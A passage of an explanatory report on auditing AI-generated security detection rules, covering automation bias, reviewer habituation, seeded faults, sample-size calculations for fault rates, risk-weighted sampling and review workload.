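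Recording a verdict before seeing the tests should reduce this effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide first. But people may still change a correct answer after seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold. In 38 of these cases, or 7% of all assessments, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one.

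A reviewer should therefore have to give a specific reason for any change. Keeping both verdicts also shows how often reviewers independently reach the same conclusion. *CoworkerBench* (2026) used this method to check an automated judge of AI agents' work, and reviewers who had not seen the judge's rulings agreed with 93.1% of them.

Reviewers should also record a verdict before they see the agent's explanation of its rule. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of AI-written fixes. Apart from correctness, participants favoured clear explanations of how a fix removed the vulnerability. An agent that has misread a threat report can explain its rule as clearly as one that has read it correctly.

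#### Do reviewers become less careful?

Reviewers may also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

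Reviewers may be approving more rules because the agents have improved, which would justify the approvals, or because the reviewers have become less careful. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but seeded faults would help separate the two explanations. If reviewers approve more rules but still catch the same share of seeded faults, the rules have probably improved. If they catch a smaller share, they have become less careful. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

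Other studies suggest that experienced people do not simply defer to AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners. About 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They also said they relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. These results are self-reported, and seeded faults could show whether practitioners review changes this way in practice.

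*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias in studies where experts performed realistic tasks from their own work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes seven alerts in a security operations centre that an AI companion called malicious and analysts closed as harmless. Only one was a clear error by the companion, but the analysts evidently did not accept its verdicts automatically. Noticing that a rule never fires is more like finding an attack that the AI had called harmless, and none of the seven cases was of that kind.

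The complexity of code may affect reviewers' decisions more than who wrote it. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Labelling a change as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect. A team should therefore seed faults in complex rules as well as short ones.

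### How many rules to check

Suppose 5% of a team's rules are faulty and its reviewers never miss a fault. The chance that 59 randomly chosen rules are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If reviewers check 59 random rules and find no fault, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its rules are faulty.

If seeded faults show that reviewers catch only 60% of faults, a random rule reveals a fault 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% of the time. The reviewers then need to check 99 rules without finding a fault, because 0.97⁹⁹ is just under 5%. In general, the sample must be large enough to satisfy:

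```
(1 − f × c)^n ≤ 0.05
```

Here f is the fault rate the team wants to rule out, c is the share of faults that reviewers catch, and n is the number of rules they check.

| Reviewers catch | Clean sample to support a fault rate below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 |
| 80% | 74 | 373 |
| 60% | 99 | 498 |
| 40% | 149 | 748 |

These figures assume the team has many more rules than it samples. With perfect reviewers and a library of only 200 rules, a clean sample of 51 would support a fault rate below 5%.

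The catch rate is an estimate. If reviewers find 12 of 20 seeded faults, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%, and the lower figure would require a clean sample of more than 150 rules. The catch rate can also vary by type of fault. Reviewers might catch 60% of all seeded faults but only 10% of those involving log formats. They would then need to check about 600 rules and find no format faults to support a rate below 5% for that type alone.

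A completely clean sample is also hard to achieve, even for a good library. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, about 4% of the Sigma rules were broken. A library with that fault rate meets the 5% target, but 59 random rules from it would all be sound only about 8% of the time. A team can plan for a larger sample in which it tolerates one or two faults:

| Faults found | Sample needed if reviewers catch 100% | If they catch 60% |
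|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 99 |
| 1 | 93 | 157 |
| 2 | 124 | 208 |

Before the review starts, the team must choose the sample size and the number of faults it will tolerate. If it keeps adding rules to the sample until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

### Random and risk-weighted samples

These calculations apply only if every rule has the same chance of selection. A team may prefer to concentrate on rules where a fault is more likely or would do more harm, such as complicated rules, rules for severe attacks and rules tested only on synthetic events. This finds more faults per hour, but the raw result does not represent the whole library.

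Suppose a library of 1,000 rules contains 100 that the team considers risky. Reviewers who catch every fault check 100 rules in all:

| Group | Rules | Checked | Faulty in sample | Estimated faulty in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | 40 | 8 (20%) | 20 |
| Ordinary | 900 | 60 | 3 (5%) | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 11 (11%) | 65 (6.5%) |

The raw fault rate of 11% is too high an estimate for the whole library because risky rules make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of the library. Weighting each group by its share of the library lowers the estimate to 6.5%. Most of the faulty rules are in the ordinary group, so a team that checked only risky rules would miss them.

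The same problem arises if people check only the rules that AI reviewers flag. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers for a conference and experts accept 120 of those. Because no expert has read the other 800, the AI reviewers might have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers. *Multi-Agent Screening* proposes a random audit of 192 of the 800. The equivalent for detection rules is for people to check a random sample of the rules that passed every automatic gate.

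### When a reviewer finds a fault

The reviewer should first confirm the fault on a real log record, then correct both the rule and its test.

The team should next run a text search for every other rule in the library that expects a bare program name in `Image`, and can then turn that search into an automatic gate. This follows Huntress's recommendation that people make a judgement by hand until it is stable enough for a program to take over.

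The mistake may also have come from something that many rules share, such as a prompt, a note about the log schema or a misread threat report. If so, the team should hold back the other rules from the same source until it has checked them. It can also add the faulty rule and its misleading test to its seeded faults to give later reviewers a realistic case.

The fault still counts in the original sample after the repair. The team needs a new random sample to show that the library has improved. If reviewers have just learned to look for this fault, the team should also measure the catch rate again.

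### Does review become the bottleneck?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of AI-written code is a dead end because agents produce more changes than people can read, and the backlog grows as agents get faster. It also argues that reading the changes provides no real assurance, because people are poorly placed to notice the errors that AI-written code may contain.

A year-long study of 3.52 million changes at a large technology company, reported by LeadDev, provides some evidence of the extra work. AI-written changes led to 1.92 times as many review discussions that blocked approval and 1.39 times as many comments.

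Sampling avoids a growing review queue because the required sample size hardly depends on the size of the library. Suppose a team has 1,000 new rules and each spot check takes 20 minutes. Reading every rule would take about 333 hours. Checking a sample of 99 would take 33 hours, and checking another 40 rules, some with seeded faults and some correct, to measure the catch rate would add about 13. With 10,000 rules, reading everything would take about 3,333 hours, but checking the sample and the 40 extra rules would still take about 46 hours.

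Seeded faults also let a team test the claim that human review offers no assurance, because the share its reviewers catch shows how much assurance they provide. If they catch almost none, the claim is true of those reviewers, and the team should change the procedure or the reviewers.

A shorter check may also be good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer financial figures with seeded errors and limited how many it could look up in the original statements. One lookup caught a third of the errors, and nine caught all of them. At those rates, finding no errors in a sample could support an error rate below 5% with about 180 documents at one lookup each (about 180 lookups) or 59 documents at nine lookups each (531 lookups). The shorter check is less attractive for detection rules because a reviewer has to read the threat report either way. It could also skip the only step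 that exposes a certain kind of fault, such as looking at a real log record.

But sampling does not remove many faulty rules. If 50 of the 1,000 rules are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of faults, reading every rule would find about 30 of them, while reading a sample of 99 would find about three. Automatic gates, such as those RuleForge and FORGE place ahead of their human reviewers, have to do most of the filtering. If the sample suggests that too many faulty rules are getting through, the team can hold back the batch and improve the gates before releasing more rules.
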